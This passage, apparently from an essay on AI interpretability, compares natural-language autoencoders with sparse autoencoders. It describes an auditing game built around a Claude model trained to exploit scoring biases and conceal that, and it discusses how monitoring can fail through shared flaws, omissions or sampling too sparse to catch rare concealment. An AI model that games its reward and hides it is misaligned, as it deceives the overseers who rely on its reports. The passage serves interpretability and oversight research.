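This formula doesn't require the description to be readable. The researchers first trained both models on summaries of text that Claude had written, which was enough to keep the descriptions in ordinary English. After this training, the reconstructions typically accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60% to 80%. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

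NLAs have helped to explain real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

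They also compared NLAs with SAEs in an auditing game, in which AI agents had to discover the common cause of a model's odd behaviour. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier researchers had trained to exploit 47 supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with an NLA sometimes succeeded without seeing any of the model's training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the game.

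The SAE failed even though it had features for individual biases, including the one about chocolate. It had no feature for the idea that connected them. Grouping the features might have supplied that connection, but nobody tried it here. The comparison also favoured the NLA, which started as a copy of the altered model and so had implicit knowledge of the documents that described the biases. The NLA also didn't help the agents find significantly more of the individual behaviours.

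NLAs don't solve the problem of scale either. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens. The researchers consider longer transcripts impractical. Each NLA description covers a single activation, and NLAs can't currently explain how representations combine across layers or what algorithm a model uses. Researchers still need features and connections, or something like them, to explain that.

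### Who checks the reader?

Olah's main worry about automating interpretability was whether people should trust the AI that does it. There may be ways around this problem, but Olah expected many of them to make interpretability more likely to fail when other safety methods fail. If a company uses similar AI systems to monitor another system's behaviour and to interpret its activations, a single flaw could defeat both checks. Olah also compared automated interpretability to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which no person can follow.

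This worry applies to NLAs, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model that researchers want to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it might still be honest when the original model isn't, since training rewards it for describing the activation fully. The auditing game gives this some support, because the NLA sometimes revealed behaviour that the altered model had learned to hide. But the descriptions also contain many false claims about the text the model is reading, and further training didn't make these less common. For example, a description of a passage about Korean history named a source that the passage never mentions.

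The usual reply is that people can check part of the work, an approach Olah called AI-assisted interpretability. Claims about the general theme of a text are more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. Researchers can also use the AI only to suggest hypotheses, then test them some other way. For example, anyone could confirm that the mistranslated training examples existed, without having to trust the description that led to them.

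Spot checks work less well for rare problems. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand for signs that Claude knew it was being tested, and they agreed with an AI grader 97% of the time. That is reassuring about common errors, but if only one description in 10,000 concealed something important, a random sample of 186 would have less than a 2% chance of including it. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a person can't check a claim that the description doesn't make.

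With a good second level of structure, people would know which kinds of feature a network has, so they could ask the AI about each kind and notice if it left one out. Automation and organisation are therefore less opposed than Olah's essay makes them seem.

### Is full understanding the wrong goal?

Some researchers think that neither people nor AI systems need to understand a whole network. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved in this direction after testing whether SAEs helped detect harmful requests, including kinds that weren't in the training examples. In March 2025, it reported that a linear probe, which classifies requests using one weighted sum of the activations, was nearly perfect. Classifiers that used a few SAE features did noticeably worse on the new kinds of request, and training the SAE on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team decided that SAEs were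 still useful but unlikely to transform interpretability, and made fundamental research on them a lower priority.

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and other members of the team argued more generally for what they called pragmatic interpretability. They recommended starting from a concrete safety problem, choosing a task that can measure progress on it, and trying the simplest method first.

This seems like a sound way to judge tools. A map of features that takes a year to make should do something that a probe or a well-chosen question to the model can't. But harmful requests are easy for a probe to detect, because researchers know what they are looking for and have labelled examples. When Opus 4.6 started answering in Russian, nobody would have thought to train a probe for "believes the user is secretly a Russian speaker". SAEs also compare better with probes on other tasks. In Liu and colleagues'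 steering experiments, the existing SAE methods beat a probe's direction in 21 of 24 comparisons.

The narrower goal also gives up Olah's hope of supporting claims such as "this model will never manipulate anyone". A probe can detect the kinds of manipulation it has learned to recognise, but it can't rule out others. This loss matters little to people who think such claims are out of reach, but those who think very capable systems will require them have a reason to keep looking for structure, even if simpler tools perform better in most current comparisons.

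An experiment in the auditing game could inform both sides. Researchers could give some agents an ordinary list of SAE features and others the same features in groups, then compare how often each set of agents finds the common cause. The agents that used SAEs had the separate clues but needed to connect them, so if grouping features has any practical use, it should help there.
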